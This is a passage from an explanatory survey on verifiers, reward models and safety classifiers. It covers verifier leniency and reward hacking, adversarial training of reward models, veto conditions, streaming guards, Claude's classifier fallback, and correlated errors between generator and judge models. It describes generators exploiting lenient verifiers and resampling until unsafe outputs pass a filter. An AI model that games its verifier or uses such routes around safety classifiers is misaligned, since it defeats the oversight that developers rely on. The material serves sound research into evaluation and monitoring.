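A better verifier does not fix what the rubric leaves out. Even when the generator was trained with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained generator, while judges assessing overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained generator's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including certain content, so the generator included more of it. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the panel is an imperfect standard, though its agreement with human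 graders was in the range reported between humans.

Developers who cannot afford a panel may be able to detect the problem from the generator itself. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the generator the rubric, sampled responses, and compared how likely those responses were with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the generator learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training verifier's score kept rising almost to the end of every run.

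### Lenient, noisy and harmlessly wrong verifiers

These experiments had to use another model or a benchmark in place of the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute the truth exactly. A computer policy allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the type of data. The generator has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. Because the features have only 124,416 possible combinations, the program can work out which features caused each decision and score every explanation.

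The researchers then damaged the verifier in different ways, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version for 150 steps, and scored the results with the exact program. Before this training, the model scored 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
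| Language model reads the explanations | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards finding relevant ones | 0.692 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards citing enough to fix the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |

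The two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features scored explanations above their true value. The generator exploited both by citing more features than necessary. In one late example, it cited eight when only three mattered. In the first run with the "citing enough" verifier, the verifier's score on held-out cases was 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667.

Random misreading made the verifier too strict on average and weakened the training signal, but it didn't teach the generator a particular way to exploit the verifier. Even so, heavy noise left true scores about as low as hacking did. The noisy verifier's own scores also fell, so a developer could see that something was wrong, whereas the lenient verifiers gave excellent scores. The verifier that checked only decisions gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the generator learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

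Some inaccurate verifiers did little or no harm. The one with a missing rule scored explanations far too low but usually ranked them correctly, and the training algorithm depends mostly on the ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training, how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the generator, lenient verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones.

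That ratio is uncertain. In a second implementation it was 3.2, with a plausible range from 1.0 to 10.5. The "citing enough" verifier did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and clear damage in seven, but much less than in the original experiment. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Other work also complicates the advice to prefer strict verifiers. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances on school arithmetic. Because those acceptances were random, a generator couldn't learn to exploit them as it can with leniency that follows a pattern.

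### Training the verifier against an adversary

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend penalising irrelevant content in rewards like theirs, which closes an exploit they already knew about. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, try to find exploits automatically. One model rewrites correct steps from mathematics solutions, and a PRM judges the results. The rewriting model gains a point if the PRM accepts an incorrect step, gets nothing if the PRM catches it, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The PRM gains a point for each right judgement and loses one for each wrong judgement. As the errors become subtler, the PRM trains on harder examples. Half of its training examples are original correct steps. The rest come from the current rewriting model and earlier versions of it, which are included so that the PRM still catches old errors.

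Juneja and colleagues report that guiding other models with this PRM raised their accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average over the strongest earlier PRM, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Simple averages of the main results across four models and five mathematics benchmarks show smaller gains, of about 2 to 3 points. The new PRM was no better than the earlier one on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training data. The gains came almost entirely from the other benchmarks, which suggests that the varied errors helped the PRM generalise.

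These tests measure how well the PRM guides a fixed generator. They do not involve training a new generator against the finished PRM, which is how the Skywork and Qwen models failed. The adversary also rewrites only one step at a time, so the PRM may get little training on exploits that involve a whole solution, such as writing one harmless sentence and stopping. A program decides whether each rewritten step is correct, partly by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. If that program makes systematic mistakes, the PRM can learn them.

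## Can a separate evaluator stop an output, or only choose among outputs?

A reward model does not stop an output by itself, even if no generator can exploit it. It only returns a score, and the decoding program determines what happens next. If every candidate for a prompt scores below 0.2, one program may return the highest-scoring candidate, while another with a threshold of 0.5 shows the user an error message.

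### Four tests of a veto

An evaluator has a veto over outputs if the system around it passes four tests:

1. The system can return nothing. If it must return one of the candidates, rejecting all of them has no effect.
2. The surrounding program has to obey the verdict. A program that records a rejection and releases the output anyway has a monitor, not a veto.
3. The verdict comes before the output takes effect. Text takes effect when someone reads it, and an agent's action takes effect when it runs.
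4. The generator can't simply resample until something passes. If an evaluator misses 5% of bad outputs, a generator that writes only bad ones needs 20 attempts on average to get one through.

The evaluator's developers often do not control whether a system passes these tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a safety classifier that only supplies a signal. The application can then stop the text, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. In the last case, the classifier cannot stop the output, however accurate it is.

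### Applying the tests to selection and search

The table applies the tests to methods that hold back all output until they have finished.

| Method | Can return nothing | Program must obey a rejection | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No | No, it uses only the ranking | N draws |
| Rejection sampling, at most K draws | Yes | Yes | K draws |
| Beam search with a PRM | No | No, it uses only the ranking | Fixed number per step |
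| Beam search with a symbolic filter and a PRM | Not with its fallbacks | Yes, for steps the filter can check | Limited retries, then a fallback |

Best-of-N doesn't let the verifier reject every candidate, so it could return an unacceptable output in the earlier three-output example. Requiring the winning candidate to meet a threshold score fixes this. The program then returns nothing when all N candidates score below the threshold, which happens exactly as often as in rejection sampling with a cap of N draws.

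When draws are capped, the verifier can block an output only if the program returns nothing after every draw is rejected. The right cap depends on the verifier's purpose. Extra draws in mathematics give the generator more chances to find a correct answer, but in a safety filter they also give the verifier more chances to miss a harmful output, so a single draw may be best.

In beam search, a PRM can end a particular line of reasoning but not the whole search. If the program keeps two of eight prefixes and all eight contain an error, the search continues from two faulty prefixes.

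If candidates include actions, withholding the final answer does not undo them. An agent that tries a task five times may send five emails before the verifier chooses the best attempt. To pass the timing test, the system must run the attempts in isolated copies of the environment or check each action before executing it.

### A hard filter before the reward model

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a filter that can reject steps with a PRM that only ranks them. The generator writes each step of a mathematics or science problem in a fixed format that names an operation, its inputs and its result. A conventional program checks the format, repeats the calculation and compares the units. It discards any step that fails, and the PRM scores only the remaining steps.

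The filter doesn't check whether a calculation is relevant. In the paper's example, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 3 metres per second, which is 9 joules. A step that calculates the object's momentum instead, 6 kilogram-metres per second, passes because its arithmetic is correct and its units are consistent. Zi and colleagues trained the PRM to score such steps lower, using 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 altered ones that pass the filter but apply the wrong formula or variable. The PRM only ranks candidates, so if they are all irrelevant, the search continues with an irrelevant step.

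With eight candidates from a small Qwen model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.5% with the filter and 47.8% without it. Majority voting reached 48.1%, and coverage was 61.4%. The filter also reduced the PRM's scoring work by 28%. The paper's text reports an accuracy gain of 4.5 points on MATH for the same computation, but its results table shows 3.3.

The system can bypass the filter in two ways, so the filter is not a complete veto. First, no program can check some steps, such as a geometric insight, so the system relies on the PRM alone for these. This happened for 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus problems and for 38.5% in geometry. Second, if the generator repeatedly fails to produce a valid solution in the required format, the system lets it answer in ordinary prose and tries to translate the answer into that format. If the translation fails, the system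 keeps the prose answer but uses it only when no verified answer exists.

These fallbacks make sense on a benchmark, where a blank answer scores zero. The developer would have to remove them for a user who would rather have no answer than an unchecked one.

The filter also depends on the numbers it receives. A small language model extracts the given quantities from each question and gets all of them right 95.2% of the time. In the other cases, the filter may approve correct arithmetic on wrong or incomplete data.

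### Stopping partway through an answer

A program can also abandon an answer before the generator has finished it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, analyse a rule for doing this, which they call dynamic abstention. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and abstaining is worth some amount $r_\perp$ in between. That amount represents the value of the alternative, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. Let $V(x, y_{1:t})$ be the probability that the generator will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current prefix. The program stops as soon as

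$$V(x, y_{1:t}) < r_\perp.$$

Suppose abstaining is worth 0.3. The generator starts with a 60% chance of success, then makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 20%. Continuing is now worth 0.2 on average, so stopping gains 0.1.

If the program knows $V$ exactly, the rule is never worse on average than letting the generator finish every answer, or than abstaining every time. It is strictly better than always finishing if the generator ever reaches a prefix whose value is below $r_\perp$. Each stop replaces a continuation worth less than $r_\perp$ with $r_\perp$, and the rule does not change the other answers. It is at least as good as deciding from the prompt alone, because it makes the same check at the start and then keeps checking.

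The rule can still stop too early. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.5 and the current chance of success is 45%, but the next sentence will either raise that chance to 90% or lower it to zero, with equal probability. Stopping now gives 0.5. Waiting for one sentence and then applying the rule gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting. They show that the rule is at least as good as a single check at a fixed later point if prefixes that fall below the threshold can't rise back above it by then.

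The rule is also provably the best possible when the generator is optimal. This matters little in practice, because an optimal generator would correctly answer every question that has an answer it can write, so abstention would prevent almost no errors.

In practice, the program has to estimate $V$. Davidov and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, labeling every token by whether the final answer was correct. The network takes the generator's internal state at each token as input, so it is not fully separate from the generator. They tested it on two small models with OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions it still answered when the threshold made it abstain on 90% of the set.

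| Generator | No abstention | Best other method | Dynamic abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43% | 75% | 91% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |

Reaching these accuracies means losing most of the correct answers too. On 100 problems, Phi-3-mini gives about 16 correct answers and 84 wrong ones without abstention, and about 6 correct answers and 4 wrong ones with 90% abstention. Abstaining this often is worthwhile only if wrong answers do serious harm or the fallback is good.

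The method also helped avoid toxic text. When the Qwen model abstained on 30% of prompts, none of its remaining responses in the test were toxic. The strongest alternative had to abstain on 60% to match this. A finite test can't establish that the true rate of toxic responses is zero, and few general assistants could withhold 30% of their responses.

Whether dynamic abstention amounts to a veto depends on what the program does after abstaining. If it hands the question to a person, the generator never completes an answer. If it restarts the same generator, the method becomes a form of rejection sampling that uses less compute on failed attempts.

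### Guards that check text as it appears

Chat systems usually show text while the generator is still writing it, so a safety classifier that needs the complete response can classify it only after the user has read the text. Holding back the whole response would solve this but make users wait. Streaming guards instead check the response as it is generated.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of its evaluator. One reads a complete response and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe, and the developer chooses whether to treat "controversial" as unsafe. The streaming version has an extra layer that classifies each token as it arrives. According to Lenin and colleagues, it requires two unsafe tokens in a row so that it doesn't react to a single odd token.

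Judging unfinished text reduces accuracy somewhat. Lenin and colleagues quote an average F1 score of 80.4% across six English benchmarks for the largest streaming version, and 83.6% for the version of the same size that judges complete responses. F1 combines the share of unsafe responses that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead of tokens. A buffer holds each sentence until the guard has approved the response up to that point. Meanwhile, the generator writes the next sentence, so the user mainly waits for the first one. If the guard flags a sentence, the user never sees it.

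Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. On WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, it caught 88.7% within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for the largest streaming Qwen3Guard. Their false rejection rates there were similar, at 4.5% and 4.0%.

A guard that detects an unsafe response early may be classifying the prompt instead of the response. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. About 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could learn to predict the label from the prompt and ignore the response.

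To test for this, they built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. On the harmful responses, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began. This guard still averaged an F1 of 72.8% on the six benchmarks.

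A guard that judges a response mainly by its prompt adds little to a filter that reads only prompts, and it is likely to miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. SentGuard's training data included paired safe and unsafe responses, which should discourage this shortcut, but we can't tell whether it did from the share of unsafe responses caught within two sentences.

Lenin and colleagues corrected their guard with 106,043 new responses, in which each safe response had an unsafe counterpart written by the same generator for the same prompt. In an earlier attempt that used different generators for the two responses, accuracy on the matched pairs rose to 88%, but benchmark F1 hardly changed. The researchers suspect the guard had partly learned to recognise each generator's style.

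For the released guard, the developers averaged the weights of the original and corrected models. Average F1 rose to 83.6%. Across all six benchmarks, false rejections fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and missed harmful responses fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. The developers based some of the new training examples on the guard's errors on these benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on other data.

Averaging the weights also made the guard worse at detecting harm that starts partway through. In an earlier round of training, the averaged model caught 47.6% of such cases, while the corrected model alone caught 72.6%. The developers still preferred the averaged model because its benchmark F1 was higher, at 81.0% compared with 76.3%. A developer who mainly wants to stop harmful text early might prefer the corrected model.

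If a token-level guard reacts 20 tokens after harm begins, the user has already seen those tokens and the guard can't retract them. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most serious kinds of harm. SentGuard's buffer keeps harmful text from getting through because of a late verdict, but the guard can still approve such text by mistake.

### How Claude's classifiers stop a response

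Anthropic uses safety classifiers in its commercial Claude products. Its *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request: Claude Fable 5.1 and 5, Opus 5.5 and 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When software calls the models directly, classifiers have been able to end a response partway through since Claude 4, according to *Handle streaming refusals*, also from Anthropic.

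*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the system at Fable 5's launch in June. A classifier's block and the model's own refusal both carry the stop reason "refusal". Developers can usually tell them apart because a separate field names the classifier that caused a block, although the details are sometimes missing. Only the block overrides the generator, since the model's own refusal is part of what the generator writes.

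A classifier can stop Fable 5 from answering, but if the developer has enabled fallback, another Claude model receives the request and may still answer it. If the block comes partway through a response, the system keeps the text already sent, marks the switch, and lets Opus 4.8 continue from there. If the fallback model also refuses, the user gets a refusal.

This fits the safeguards' purpose of withholding Fable's most advanced abilities in particular fields. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models. Cybersecurity requests currently fall back to Opus 4.8, and biology requests to Opus 5. Switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps. If a user turns it off, a block pauses the conversation.

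According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8. Only Opus 5.5 falls back for certain biology and language-model development requests, which go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract either model's internal reasoning get no fallback, so the classifiers that detect them come closest to a full veto.

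Anthropic runs the classifiers itself, so an application can't ignore a block and let the same model continue. The system passes the timing test only when it blocks before any text appears, since a later block leaves the earlier text in place. Bricken and colleagues warn that resampling the same request from the same model triggers another block, because the flagged content is still in the conversation.

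Repeated attempts have also become more expensive. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. It now charges for such blocks in biology, reasoning extraction and frontier model development, where it reports its lowest rates of false rejection. The charge discourages retries without limiting their number, and Anthropic says it is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

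Anthropic had also planned to weaken some Fable 5 answers without telling the user, but reversed that decision. The system still releases an answer when it silently weakens one, so this is not a veto. Users who don't know an answer was weakened may mistake it for the model's best work and have no reason to report an error. Anthropic's apps now show a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it.

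Other companies' applications may show their users less. Bricken and colleagues note that if a block comes before any text, the streamed response contains no marker for the switch. The final usage record still identifies the model that answered, but users see this only if the application displays it.

### How much a veto lets through

Even a veto that passes all four tests releases some unsafe outputs and blocks many safe ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is unsafe, and an evaluator catches 95% of unsafe outputs and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones. For a million outputs, these invented rates give the following results.

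| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

About one released output in 20,000 is unsafe, compared with one in 1,000 without the evaluator. But only 950 of the 10,940 blocked outputs, or about 9%, are unsafe, because safe outputs are so common. For half of the blocked outputs to be unsafe, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

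At SentGuard's benchmark rate of 7.41%, only about 1% of blocks would be justified. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than benchmark responses, so the real share of justified blocks should be higher.

A fallback model makes false rejections less serious. Most of the 9,990 harmless requests would get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, so the developer can set a stricter threshold. Similarly, in dynamic abstention, a more valuable fallback raises $r_\perp$ and makes the program stop sooner. Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as deliberately broad and tells users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity.

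The figure of one in 20,000 also assumes that the system stops after the evaluator blocks an output. Suppose all the unsafe outputs come from one request in 1,000, for which the generator never writes anything safe, and the evaluator has an independent 5% chance of missing each unsafe output. If the system allows ten attempts per request, it releases an unsafe output for 40% of these requests, or about one in 2,500 of all released outputs. If it resamples without limit, it eventually releases an unsafe output for every such request, and the rate returns to one in 1,000, the same as with no evaluator.

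## How independent is the evaluator from the generator?

The estimate that ten attempts would release an unsafe output for 40% of the worst requests assumed that the evaluator has the same independent 5% chance of missing an unsafe output on each attempt. Many evaluators are language models trained on much the same text as the generator. If they tend to miss exactly the mistakes the generator makes, many of those mistakes will get through even when the evaluator's veto is properly enforced.

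### Separate programs, shared errors

A verifier can have a separate code path from the generator, meaning that it runs as its own program or call and the generator can't edit its verdict. It can also have different weights or training data. Finally, it can have independent errors, meaning that it is no more likely to accept this generator's mistakes than equally subtle mistakes from another source. Developers can set up a separate code path in an afternoon, but they have to measure the verifier's errors to find out whether they are independent.

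*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh context, and on average it accepted 71% of the wrong ones. The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. Even after the researchers adjusted for each verifier's leniency and for how convincing each generator's mistakes were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. A verifier that accepts half of other models' comparable mistakes would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

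Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When the models retried the questions they had got wrong, without seeing their earlier answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

Asking the model a narrower question helped somewhat. The model named a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail in a fresh context without seeing either answer. This check reversed 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The weights were the same throughout, so a verifier's errors can become a little more independent of the generator's even when the two share weights.

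A generator and an evaluator with different weights may still come from the same base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model ranked variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying language models already had these leanings before they became reward models. A generator and a reward model built on the same base could therefore share leanings that the preference data never contained. This is only indirect evidence about verification, because the study measured which words the models preferred, not whether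 they missed mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

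Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since models that otherwise have little in common tend to choose the same tempting wrong option. A verifier will still accept that option, whatever the reason for the agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same wrong choice in 87% of cases. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of its 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

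For panels of judging models, researchers convert the average correlation $\rho$ between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. Kohli scored answers against the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

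Current models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
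| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from competing companies had the most similar errors. Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain some of this similarity. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent mistakes 4% of the time, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.49.

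A correlation between frontier and open models of only 0.07 suggests pairing the two kinds, but the benefit is smaller than it looks. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the chance that the second is wrong where the first is wrong is

$$e_2 + \rho\sqrt{\frac{e_2(1-e_2)(1-e_1)}{e_1}}.$$

A second judge is useful only if it is accurate and its errors differ from the first judge's. If two frontier judges each have an 8% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong. If the second is instead an open judge with a 34% error rate and a correlation of 0.07, it is wrong in about 45% of those cases, and it would also dispute a third of the frontier judge's correct choices.

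Choosing a verifier from a different model family may make its errors more independent of the generator's, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern among the small open models they tested on one dataset, but a weak reverse pattern on another.

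### Whether judges favour their relatives

A judge may prefer answers from its own family because they are better, which can badly distort measurements of bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. When they measured how much more each judge favoured its own family than the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

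One study compared how judges from different model families evaluated the same answers. On average, a judge's support for answers from its own family was 6.7 percentage points higher than the other judges' support for those answers. The gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it persisted after controlling for human ratings of quality. Text from their own family was also more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. The order of the answers mattered even more, since swapping them changed the winner in 55% of cases.

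If judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar, hiding the author's name should do little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of it. A judge can also favour its own work without ranking it first. Judges put the Qwen model's answers first less than 1% of the time, yet Qwen ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

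The bias varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and the opposite tendency in Llama 3 8B. The bias also extends to models outside the judge's family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores for 39 models with how similar each model's answers were to the judge's. It found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between score and similarity, even after controlling for accuracy.

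The preference matters for a safety filter if it affects rejections. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts and found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from their own model family.

### Verification with a shared base model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested how a shared origin between generator and verifier affects rejection sampling, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Verification improved accuracy least when a model checked its own solutions and most when the verifier came from another model family. This difference could partly reflect room for improvement, because a strong model has little room to improve on its own solutions, while the other generators it checks are often weaker. But verifiers also accepted wrong solutions more often when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's,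 and false acceptances don't depend on how much room the generator has to improve.

Self-checking helped the strongest reasoning models least. Qwen3 models already wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a further check by the same model may add little.

A verifier's ability to find errors depends on more than whether it is the same model as the generator. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so GPT-5 was better at catching its own errors than Gemini's. A shared base model can also be useful when the verifier's scores are used to train the generator. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with a different base from the generator, or trained on different kinds of prompt, worked well for best-of-N sampling but less well as a reward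 for reinforcement learning.

### Training the verifier into the generator

A developer can remove the verifier from the finished system by training the generator to imitate best-of-N, a method called best-of-N distillation. The program runs best-of-N on many prompts, saves the winners, and trains the generator to make them more likely. If $p_N$ is the distribution of winners and $\pi$ is the new generator, training minimises

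$$-\sum_y p_N(y)\ln \pi(y),$$

which is lowest when $\pi = p_N$. In the earlier three-output example, best-of-4 returned A, B and C with probabilities 0.240, 0.416 and 0.344. A perfectly distilled generator writes them with those probabilities in a single draw, with no verifier running.

Applying best-of-4 again, this time to the distilled generator, gives the same distribution as best-of-16 on the original, because the best of four winners is the best of sixteen draws. C's probability rises to 81%, and A's falls to 0.3%.

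Distillation puts the verifier's preferences into the generator's weights, and someone with the generator from before and after distillation can recover them. Christian and colleagues treat the log-ratio of any two language models' probabilities as an implicit reward, like the one described earlier. In the example, distillation multiplies A's probability by 0.34, B's by 2.1 and C's by 3.4, which reproduces the verifier's ranking. Distillation also copies the verifier's mistakes. A generator distilled from best-of-100 would write the overrated 1-in-1,000 response from the earlier example 9.5% of the time.

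A generator distilled from a verifier may follow the verifier's preferences on familiar wording but depart from them on new text. Razin and colleagues found a similar weakness in implicit reward models, which relied more on particular tokens than ordinary reward models built from the same language models and data. The implicit models also usually ranked responses less accurately after paraphrasing or translation. A distilled generator also loses the option of rejecting an output after writing it.

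### One model in both roles

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both write and verify mathematical proofs. They first trained a verifier on experts' grades to list a proof's flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Since a verifier could get the score right while inventing the flaws, they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. They then started the generator from the verifier's weights and rewarded it for proofs that the verifier scored highly.

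The generator started from a verifier's weights but still judged its own work poorly. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Training therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the assessment, so that the generator earned more reward for identifying a flaw than for rating a flawed proof correct.

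In the final system, a single model wrote, assessed, and revised the proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. Human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

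So a verifier can be useful without weights of its own, at least after training that rewards honest self-assessment. But a proof with a kind of flaw that the model doesn't recognise passes all 64 checks, so they are less independent than 64 separate examiners would be. The experts' grades therefore matter more here than the model's own.

### Is the verifier only a way of reshaping the generator's output?

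If one model can do both jobs, the distinction between generator and verifier may seem to be a matter of bookkeeping. The argument for that view runs as follows:

1. Every generator–verifier pair, used with a fixed rule, defines one distribution over outputs.
2. A single language model could have that same distribution.
3. The verifier therefore only reshapes sampling and is not a distinct authority.

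The premise about generator-verifier pairs is true of all the sampling methods described earlier, as long as "no answer" counts as an output. It needs a qualification when the verifier uses information that the generator lacks. For example, a verifier that inspects the files an agent has changed may accept a report, then reject the same report after the files change again. The pair then has a different output distribution for each state of the computer, and a model that reads only the prompt can't match them all.

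The premise about a single model is almost true in principle. The right reward could turn the generator into a model with nearly any chosen distribution, because the log-ratio of any two models defines a reward. The resulting model could make the probability of a rejected output arbitrarily small, but not exactly zero, because a language model ordinarily gives every token some probability.

A single model that matches a generator paired with a verifier may be hard to find. A generator that writes random routes, paired with a program that checks them, will eventually return a Hamiltonian cycle. A single model with the same output distribution would have to write a valid cycle on its first attempt, and the model that Razin and colleagues trained to recognise cycles never wrote one. A single model can match the pair if it is allowed to search and check privately before it answers, but it then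 contains a verifier.

Even if both premises were exactly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. If one company requires two signatures on every cheque and another requires one, they might issue identical cheques in an honest year, but only the first has someone who could have stopped a fraudulent one. Authority depends on what would happen if one of a system's parts changed, and the distribution of outputs describes only what the system does with its present parts.

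Suppose an attack raises the generator's probability of writing some harmful text D from one in a billion to one half. If the attack also works on a single model with the same output distribution the pair had before the attack, nothing else stops that model from releasing D. The pair never releases D if the verifier always rejects it and the system is allowed to return no output. Best-of-4 has to return one of its candidates, so it would still release D about 6% of the time, when all four are D. The sceptical conclusion is therefore close to the truth for best-of-N, but not for a verifier with an enforced veto.

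The developer can also replace the verifier without changing the generator. If the old verifier accepted programs with a certain security hole, a new one can reject them the day it is installed, while retraining a single model that does both jobs might change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. This advantage shrinks if the generator was trained on the old verifier's scores, because it has already learned to produce outputs that verifier scored highly.

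Giving each candidate a separate verdict also leaves a record that an auditor can check. The auditor can recheck a random sample of accepted outputs to find false acceptances and a sample of rejected ones to find false rejections. If 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs are all good, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted outputs are bad. The evaluator doesn't need separate weights for this, so a developer could audit DeepSeekMath-V2's assessments in the same way.

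None of this makes the verdict correct. A learned verifier reads the text the generator wrote, and the same wording can mislead both. The verifier in the example blocks D only if the attack doesn't also change its verdict. The medical-image models gave their verdicts in separate calls that a developer could have logged, enforced or replaced, but they still approved most of their own wrong answers. In a log, those approvals would have looked like ordinary passes until someone with better information rechecked them.

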